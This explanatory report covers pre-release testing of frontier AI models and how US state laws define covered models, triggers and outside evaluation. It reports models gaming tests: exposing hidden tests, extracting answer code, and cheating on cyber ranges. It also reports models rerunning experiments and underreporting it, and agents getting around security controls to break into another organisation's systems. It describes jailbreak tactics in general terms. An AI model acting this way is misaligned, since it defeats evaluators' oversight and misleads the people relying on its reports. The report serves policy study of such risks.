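# Testing frontier AI models before release: short testing windows and the role of US states

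## What it means to test a frontier model before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include models in Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families. The same model can write software, answer questions about medicine or law and, once a developer connects it to the right tools, operate a computer for hours. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. According to Brookings in *What is California's AI safety law?*, California's threshold is more than 10^26 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

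Testing before release means checking a frontier model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. The concern is extreme harm, such as help with a biological weapon, an attack on a power grid, or a model that its operators can no longer control. Recent state laws call this catastrophic risk and define it roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Testing before release matters because a release is hard to undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but by then people have used it, and nobody can recall a model whose files anyone could download. Developers already run such tests, but people disagree about whether the law should require them, who should run them, and whether a launch should have to wait for the results.

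### From training to release

Work on a frontier model starts with pre-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe this as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, during which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The resulting model holds a great deal of information but is a poor assistant. In post-training the developer refines it, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The developer alternates between training and testing until the results meet its specification, so some testing happens while the model is still being developed.

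The developer then builds a product around the model by adding a chat window, web access, and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, blocking dangerous questions and answers with a filter, or monitoring for suspicious accounts. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards diverted questions on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

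A developer's own staff usually use a model before the public does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that this internal use differs from a public release in more than the number of users. Companies often run in-house versions that comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs, which no outside customer could do.

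Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, illustrates this path. In its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that early signs in training worried it enough to hold a 24-hour review before wide internal use, which it had never done before. Staff got the model on February 24. Testing then revealed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and in April Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, during monitored use by its staff. One day is an extreme case, but any test that ends before real use begins could miss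 such behaviour.

A developer can also release the same model in different forms to different groups. Anthropic offered one model to the public as Fable 5, with its safeguards on, and to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Other models may never be released. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that Anthropic did not plan to release. A testing rule that applied only at release would not cover such a model.

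Testing can happen at any point between training and release, and each choice has a drawback. Testing a snapshot saved during training gives early warning, but further training may change the model. Testing the finished model avoids that problem, but by then the company may have been using it internally for weeks. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of developers, *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), one company said that outside safety tests ended after broad internal use had begun, and another said that they ended before. Outside testers may also see an earlier version than the one released. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 when the model was released on November 9, but its observations dated from September 23, nearly seven weeks earlier, and concerned an early snapshot.

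### Capability, safeguards and conduct

A capability test measures the most a model can do. For example, testers might give a model the source code of a web browser and see whether it finds a security flaw and writes a working attack. They use better prompts, tools or further training to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They also often test a version without safeguards, because a refusal would look like inability. Anthropic kept a "helpful-only" copy of Mythos Preview for this purpose.

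In a safeguard test, testers try to misuse the model. For example, they ask the public version how to grow a dangerous virus, and when it refuses, they try again by presenting the question as a scene from a novel or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. Engineers call a trick that works a jailbreak. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. How reassuring that finding is depends on who tried, for how long and with what skill.

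Conduct tests examine whether a model misbehaves without being asked to, for example by deceiving its user or exceeding its permissions. METR (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a series of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model's interim submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR had set out to measure capability, but the exercise also provided evidence about conduct, and the capability score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheated tasks. METR also cautioned that the wording of test prompts can influence how often a model cheats. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

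The remedy depends on which kind of test went badly. A developer can put a dangerous capability behind strong safeguards, roughly as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but filters aimed at customers do little about a model that deceives the developer's own engineers.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A legislature can require a developer to publish a safety plan, to test its model, to let an outsider test it, or to wait for permission to release it. The phrase "mandatory testing" could describe any of the last three. A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, can illustrate how much these requirements differ. Larkfield has finished training a model called Heron, which its staff have used since April, and wants to release it on June 30.

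If the law asks only for a published plan, it changes little for Larkfield in June. Larkfield has already published a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, and someone checks that the launch follows it. The plan may well promise tests, but Larkfield decides which ones. Depending on the law, Larkfield may also have to publish a report on Heron itself by launch day, as it would in California.

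A duty to test means that Larkfield must find out before June 30 whether Heron could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and write down the answer. Its own staff can choose the methods and judge the results unless the law sets a standard. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026), a California proposal, would require an assessment before internal use as well as before release, so Larkfield would have had to complete its first one by April. Legislators broadly agree on two duties, publishing a plan and carrying out some form of risk assessment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found both in all nine of the laws, bills and voluntary frameworks it compared.

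Letting an outsider test Heron means Larkfield gives up some control over its June schedule. At the start of the month, it has to give an evaluator working access to the model, perhaps including a copy without safeguards, and find someone to answer questions. Ten business days of testing would be realistic, since METR (2026) had that long to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. The evaluator reports in the second half of the month, and Larkfield decides how to respond. State laws differ on whether outside evaluation is required. CSIS found that drafts of both the California and New York laws included the requirement, but it was removed before they were signed. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory.

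Under mandatory preclearance, Larkfield would file its results with an agency and could not launch Heron, on June 30 or later, until the agency agreed. Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the federal order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under a milder arrangement, the law would keep Heron off the market for a fixed period while evaluators worked, and Larkfield could then launch unless the agency objected. "Testing window" can mean this waiting period or a fixed period of access during which the developer remains free to launch.

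Suppose that on June 20 a tester finds a phrasing that gets instructions for a nerve agent past Heron's filter. If Larkfield is bound only by a plan, it does what the plan specifies. If it has a duty to test, it must record the finding but may still launch if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If the tester is external, someone outside Larkfield also knows about the flaw. But nobody outside the company can stop the June 30 launch unless the law lets an agency withhold permission or object.

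### Why developers test their own models, and why critics object

Developers have good reasons to test their own models. Post-training depends on testing, and the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) observes. Some have also promised to do so. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*, for example, include thorough testing before each new release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The objection is that a company that stands to lose money from delay also decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model and whether the result is good enough. That last judgment has become harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had outgrown many of its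 objectively scored tests and that the company's conclusions relied increasingly on subjective judgment. Bauer-Kahan complains that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from companies' voluntary reporting, and argues that accountability cannot depend on their willingness to share.

Outside evaluators help less when the developer sets the terms. METR evaluated both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summaries. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still tell readers about the redactions,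 and it shared its highest-level conclusions freely. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### Main dates

Most American law on frontier models is little more than a year old. Kwon and Casper give the signing dates of the 2025 state laws, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) gives the signing date of the 2026 federal order. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) cover the newest California bills.

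- October 2023: President Biden signs a federal order on safe AI development.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act.
- June 2026: President Trump signs a federal order on AI innovation and security.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315.
- December 2026: California legislators introduce AB 1, SB 11, SB 13 and SB 27.

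## Which models must be tested, and when

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, cannot prepare for a testing duty until it knows whether the law covers Heron and what event starts the testing period. Both are hard to define. Legislators want to cover dangerous models, but nobody knows whether a model is dangerous until someone tests it. Most laws therefore use a proxy that a developer can determine in advance.

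### Counting operations

Laws usually use training computation as a stand-in for capability. The two have tended to rise together, and developers have to plan and pay for computation, so they usually know the total in advance. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The laws in New York and Illinois use essentially the same threshold, as does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Mowshowitz points out that California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would adopt that lower figure.

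A model can easily fall between the two lines. A common approximation for training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four more are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those active parameters count.

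Suppose that Heron has 400 billion active parameters and that Larkfield trained it on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than nine times the European threshold and just below California's current one. Training on another 2 trillion tokens would have put Heron above California's threshold too.

The formula describes training on a fixed body of text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. The formula omits the computation used to generate those attempts. Under SB 53, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If Larkfield spent a further 5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, Heron's total would reach 1.01 × 10^26 and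 SB 53 would cover it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability with far less computation, and SB 53's definition does not mention the computation that went into the stronger model. The definition also does not count the computation used to run a model after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer and often do better with more time, so a developer can make a model more capable without more training.

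The operation count can also exaggerate a model's ability. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to a summary still on the research institute Epoch AI's website in September 2026. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. Computation helps identify models worth examining but does not reliably show which of them are dangerous.

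### How many models cross each line

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is over a threshold, because many developers do not publish how much computation they used in training. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be at or above 10^25 operations, but it rated only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It could not confidently rule out another 22 models. For some of the 33, it inferred the computation from benchmark scores. When it checked this method against known cases, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would place Heron anywhere from about 4.4 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26. Among real models, Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4 had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations to train, which leaves open whether it crossed California's threshold.

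The figures for late 2026 are forecasts made in spring 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected a median of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 12 to 38. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, or 10 under more cautious assumptions about investment and 80 under more aggressive ones. For the lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected growth from 23 models at the end of 2024 to a median of 165 by the end of 2028. Its yearly growth factors imply about 77 at the end of 2026.

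Testers' workload depends more on the number of new models each year than on the cumulative total. The medians in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply roughly 17 new models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP during 2026 and 32 with more than 10^25, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would nearly double the work. The actual workload could be higher, since Epoch AI's projection counts a base model and all its later variants as one. It could also be lower, because one developer may account for several models and a law can exempt small companies.

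A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year as training runs grow. Epoch AI expected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2030 and concluded that regulators would have to handle the volume or keep raising the threshold. SB 53 leaves that decision to the legislature but requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. A compute threshold is easy for developers to apply in advance but hard for outsiders to verify.

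### Company size, designation and measured capability

Most of the American proposals add a company-size threshold, mainly to spare small developers. Under SB 53, the strictest duties fall on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A revenue threshold can miss a new company that raises billions from investors and trains a leading model before it sells anything. To cover such companies, AB 1 would apply its strictest duties to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The federal draft exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties of a frontier developer.

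| Rule | Status | Training computation | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the strictest duties |
| California AB 1 | Bill | 10^25 | Over $100 million a year on frontier research for the strictest duties |
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 | Regulators can also designate smaller models |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million for any frontier developer |
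| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |

None of these size tests would cover a small company with a cheap but dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. CSIS notes that European regulators can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computation threshold. They can therefore cover dangerous models that need little computation because of distillation or efficient training, which no fixed threshold can do. But a regulator must first know that a model exists and have some reason to worry about it, and for a small developer's model that may not happen until the public already has it.

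A law could instead cover any model that scores above a set level on a test of, say, finding and exploiting software flaws. The voluntary federal scheme of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark. Measured capability is the closest of these criteria to what legislators care about, but someone must test the model to learn whether the law requires a test. The score also depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities. A more workable arrangement is to select models for initial testing by the amount of computation used to train them, then use the results to decide what happens next. SB 53 already does a weak version of this. Its strictest duties apply to developers above set levels of computation and revenue, who must then set their own capability thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

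### What starts the clock

Suppose Larkfield finished Heron's pre-training in February, let its staff use the model from April, gave it to three business partners on June 10 and planned a public launch for June 30. A law could tie a testing requirement to any of these dates.

Requiring testing at the end of training is difficult because that point is hard to identify. Larkfield kept adjusting Heron through the spring and may continue after launch. SB 53 avoids this problem in its definition of a frontier developer, which includes any company that has begun a training run it intends to take past the compute threshold. Larkfield can therefore have duties under the law before it has a finished model.

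First internal use comes before release and is easier to date than the end of training, but the law still has to define "use". An engineer who tries a half-trained snapshot for an afternoon is using it in some sense. SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't specify how many people or hours count as extensive use.

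Limited access counts as deployment in California. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model once it lets an outside party use, copy or modify it, or build it into other software. Access for three partners is enough, so Larkfield's report on Heron would be due on June 10. On the same reading, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview in April, when only selected partners got it. The statute exempts access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, because otherwise giving a model to an outside tester would trigger the duty to report. But a developer might be tempted to use this exemption for an early customer programme by describing it as an evaluation.

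Public release is the simplest trigger to enforce because everyone can see it. It also gives evaluators the finished model to test. But SB 53 allows a developer to publish its report when it deploys the model, so the trigger doesn't create a testing window by itself. To create one, a law has to require that evaluators get access a set number of days before release.

Developers also change models after launch. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version and leaves the developer to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. The federal draft would let the Secretary of Commerce set criteria. The vetoed SB 1047 covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

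A numerical threshold is predictable, but it misses changes that involve little or no training. Larkfield could connect Heron to a company's email and payment systems, let it reason for ten times as long, or lift a filter for some customers. Any of these changes might affect safety more than a month of fine-tuning. But if every update required another 30-day wait, a developer that shipped six updates a year would spend about half the year waiting, and some of those updates would fix safety problems. A sensible definition would cover changes that could plausibly invalidate the earlier test results. Deciding which changes qualify takes judgment, and someone other than the developer would have to be able to challenge that decision.

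### Why nobody can take back released weights

The choice of trigger matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the parameters set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware. If Larkfield publishes Heron's weights, it can still add a filter or close a suspicious account on its own servers, but neither step affects copies that other people have downloaded. Those people can share their copies, run them without Larkfield's filters or monitoring, and train the model further until it stops refusing requests.

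SB 53 may not cover people who remove the safeguards from open-weight models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than a threshold amount of computation. A person who downloads a large model and spends a few thousand dollars removing its refusals has not done that, so a frontier developer's duties would not apply to them. Any testing therefore has to happen before the original release, and it has to assume that the safeguards will be removed. For open-weight models, a good result on a safeguard test provides little assurance. Capability tests, including tests of what the model can do after further training, matter more.

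Epoch AI estimated that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights anyone can download, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A model of that size would meet AB 1's lower computation threshold but not SB 53's.

### Is a test at release too late?

By June 30, Larkfield's staff have used Heron for three months. During that time, someone could have stolen it, or Heron could have damaged a system the staff had connected it to. Critics of release-based rules argue that the most dangerous period may come before any customer uses the model, when it runs with fewer safeguards and more access.

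Their best evidence is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi told Newsweek that hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and broke into another organisation's infrastructure. This happened during OpenAI's research, so a duty that began with public release would not have covered it. Bauer-Kahan adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident under SB 53. Most of the statute's reportable incidents require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody may not fit any of these categories.

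A duty to test models only when they are released would also miss any model that a company never releases, and the one Axios described in August may be such a model. A demanding release test could give a company another reason to keep its strongest model internal, where outsiders see the least of it.

The obvious solution is to make internal use trigger the duty. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But Larkfield could comply by sending its first summary on June 30, after its staff had relied on Heron all spring. AB 1 would require the assessment before internal use began. That requirement would have covered OpenAI's research if the agents ran on a frontier model, though testing one model alone might not have revealed what hundreds of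 agents would do together.

Moving the duty earlier has two drawbacks. First, it would slow research considerably if every snapshot needed a full evaluation, since a developer may try many snapshots of a model for every one it releases. Staff could keep working with the previous model while they wait, which would reduce the loss, but the more the new model improves on the old one, the more they would lose by waiting. Second, the duty would be harder to enforce. Internal use, unlike a product launch, leaves no public trace, so the state would have to rely on company records, whistleblowers or evaluators stationed inside the company.

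There is also a limit to what anyone can learn about a model before it is in use. Only monitored use by Anthropic's staff exposed the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview. A ban on all internal use until testing was complete would have delayed that discovery. It makes more sense to require a short assessment before a small group starts using the model under close monitoring, and a fuller one before the developer gives it to most of its staff or lets it run experiments on its own.

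California's SB 27 is narrower. Newsweek reports that it would let the state's Office of Emergency Services delay or limit the internal deployment of models used to automate AI research. It would not cover a model that only answers staff questions about holiday policy. But much ordinary programming at a frontier developer is also AI research, so the state would have to decide which programming uses count.

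## What the tests look for

If the law covers Heron and an evaluator gets access to it on June 1, the evaluator still has to decide what to test. Most testing before release focuses on a few dangers that could cause large-scale deaths or damage. Anthropic had outside groups, including government bodies, test Claude Mythos Preview for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers also test whether a model could speed up AI research and whether their safeguards work.

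Deciding what score should cause concern is often harder than obtaining one, and models keep scoring above levels that once seemed worrying.

### Biology and chemistry

A model could give someone with little training the expertise to make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with weapons that already exist and help with new ones. A model might be able to teach a novice to make an existing weapon and still be useless to a specialist who wants to invent a worse one.

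In the cheapest test, the evaluator asks the model a set of questions about laboratory methods, or about why an experiment failed, and compares its answers with those of experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models already beat experts on several of these question sets. A low score would still be reassuring, but high scores are now normal and no longer distinguish one frontier model from another.

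In expert red-teaming, a specialist spends hours trying to get a workable plan out of the model, then judges whether the plan contains mistakes that would have stopped an attacker. The result depends heavily on the specialist and does not show whether a novice could have asked the right questions or spotted the wrong answers.

Evaluators measure how much a model helps people by running trials in which one group uses the model and a similar group uses only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is called uplift. Anthropic ran two such trials on Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Most published trials have participants only write plans, but Hong and colleagues had theirs work in a real laboratory.

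The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. Of the participants, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

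The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The trial's designers, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed, had assumed that many would and that the effect would be large.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

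The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI helped. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

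The partial results suggest a modest benefit. The share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

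The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and the novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, so better-trained users might have got more help from the same models.

The models are also old. The newest in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The trial is still good evidence that a model can excel in a biology exam yet give a beginner little help in the lab, but it is poor evidence of how much a model released in December 2026 would help. For any model, a result close to the designers' original assumption that AI would double an already substantial success rate would be alarming.

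Anthropic has to judge each new model without such a trial. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview posed a very low but not negligible risk of helping anyone produce known weapons, and a low risk with new ones, though with substantial uncertainty. The conclusion about known weapons relied on Anthropic's mitigations. By September the company was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons, according to that model's system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

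### Cyberattacks

Hacking is easier to test than biology because the whole exercise can take place on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses two kinds of exercise. Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time by having the model find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete many steps in sequence, as a real intruder would, from exploring the network to taking control of it.

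AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, none of which any model had solved before April 2025.

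Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model, which AISI tested about a month later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A certification in April that the model could not attack industrial systems would have been out of date by the middle of May.

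These scores could overstate or understate what the model can do in a real attack. The ranges had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected network. But AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. An attacker with more money could let it run longer. Models may also reach the flag by a route the tester did not intend. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so someone has to read the records of a run before trusting its score.

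AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long they would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The revision raised the implied yearly growth in task length from a factor of 2.8 to almost six.

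GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and OpenAI launched it without any catastrophe. Some people therefore think that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, an argument that Epoch AI sets out. AISI's results support the comparison, since GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks, but they are hardly evidence that neither model is dangerous. A quiet few weeks after a launch might reflect the developer's safeguards, or attackers who had not yet learned to use the model.

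Testers also measure how soon comparable abilities reach models that anyone can download. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, then examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 together and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. If the gap stays at about half a year, keeping a model like Mythos Preview from the public gives defenders only a few months to repair their systems.

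The clearest warning sign used to be a model completing a cyber range from start to finish. Now that several have, AISI plans to build ranges with active defenders and monitoring. A model that could take over one of those undetected would be much more worrying.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A model that is good at AI research poses an indirect risk. If models do most of the work of building their successors, their abilities could advance faster than anyone can test or prepare for them. Anthropic's threshold is a model that compresses two years of progress into one. In April the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

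One way to test whether a model can automate AI research is to give it a research problem and let it work alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a new method for post-training. For comparison, Epoch AI used a recent human invention that the models had never seen, a technique by which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

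Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of its gain, apparently by copying older methods. That score was 35 percent before correcting for the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and their write-ups mentioned this barely or not at all. Because of this conduct, a company that relied on these models for research would have to check everything they reported.

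Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original result. So having the idea was only part of the difficulty. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports this with two case studies. Agents worked for six days on the questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

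METR instead measured whether a company that uses AI heavily is progressing faster. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. It measured improvement with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

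The estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and models. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that share is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the rate to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work.

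Epoch AI and METR can both be right, because a model that cannot invent a training method by itself can still write code, run experiments and find errors for several hundred researchers who can. Epoch AI's test would give a warning only when AI could replace those researchers, and a company might be moving dangerously fast well before then. METR's kind of study is more useful to a legislature worried about pace. It requires access to a company's records, which no test of a finished model can replace.

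The evidence for these judgements used to be weaker. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. After its longer study, METR also reviewed the company's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further. By her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had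 met the threshold, but based this on the models it expected to build rather than those it had.

Companies do not all report the same thing. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Without a METR-style study of Google, outsiders cannot tell whether its research is moving more slowly or its thresholds are different. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

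### Safeguards

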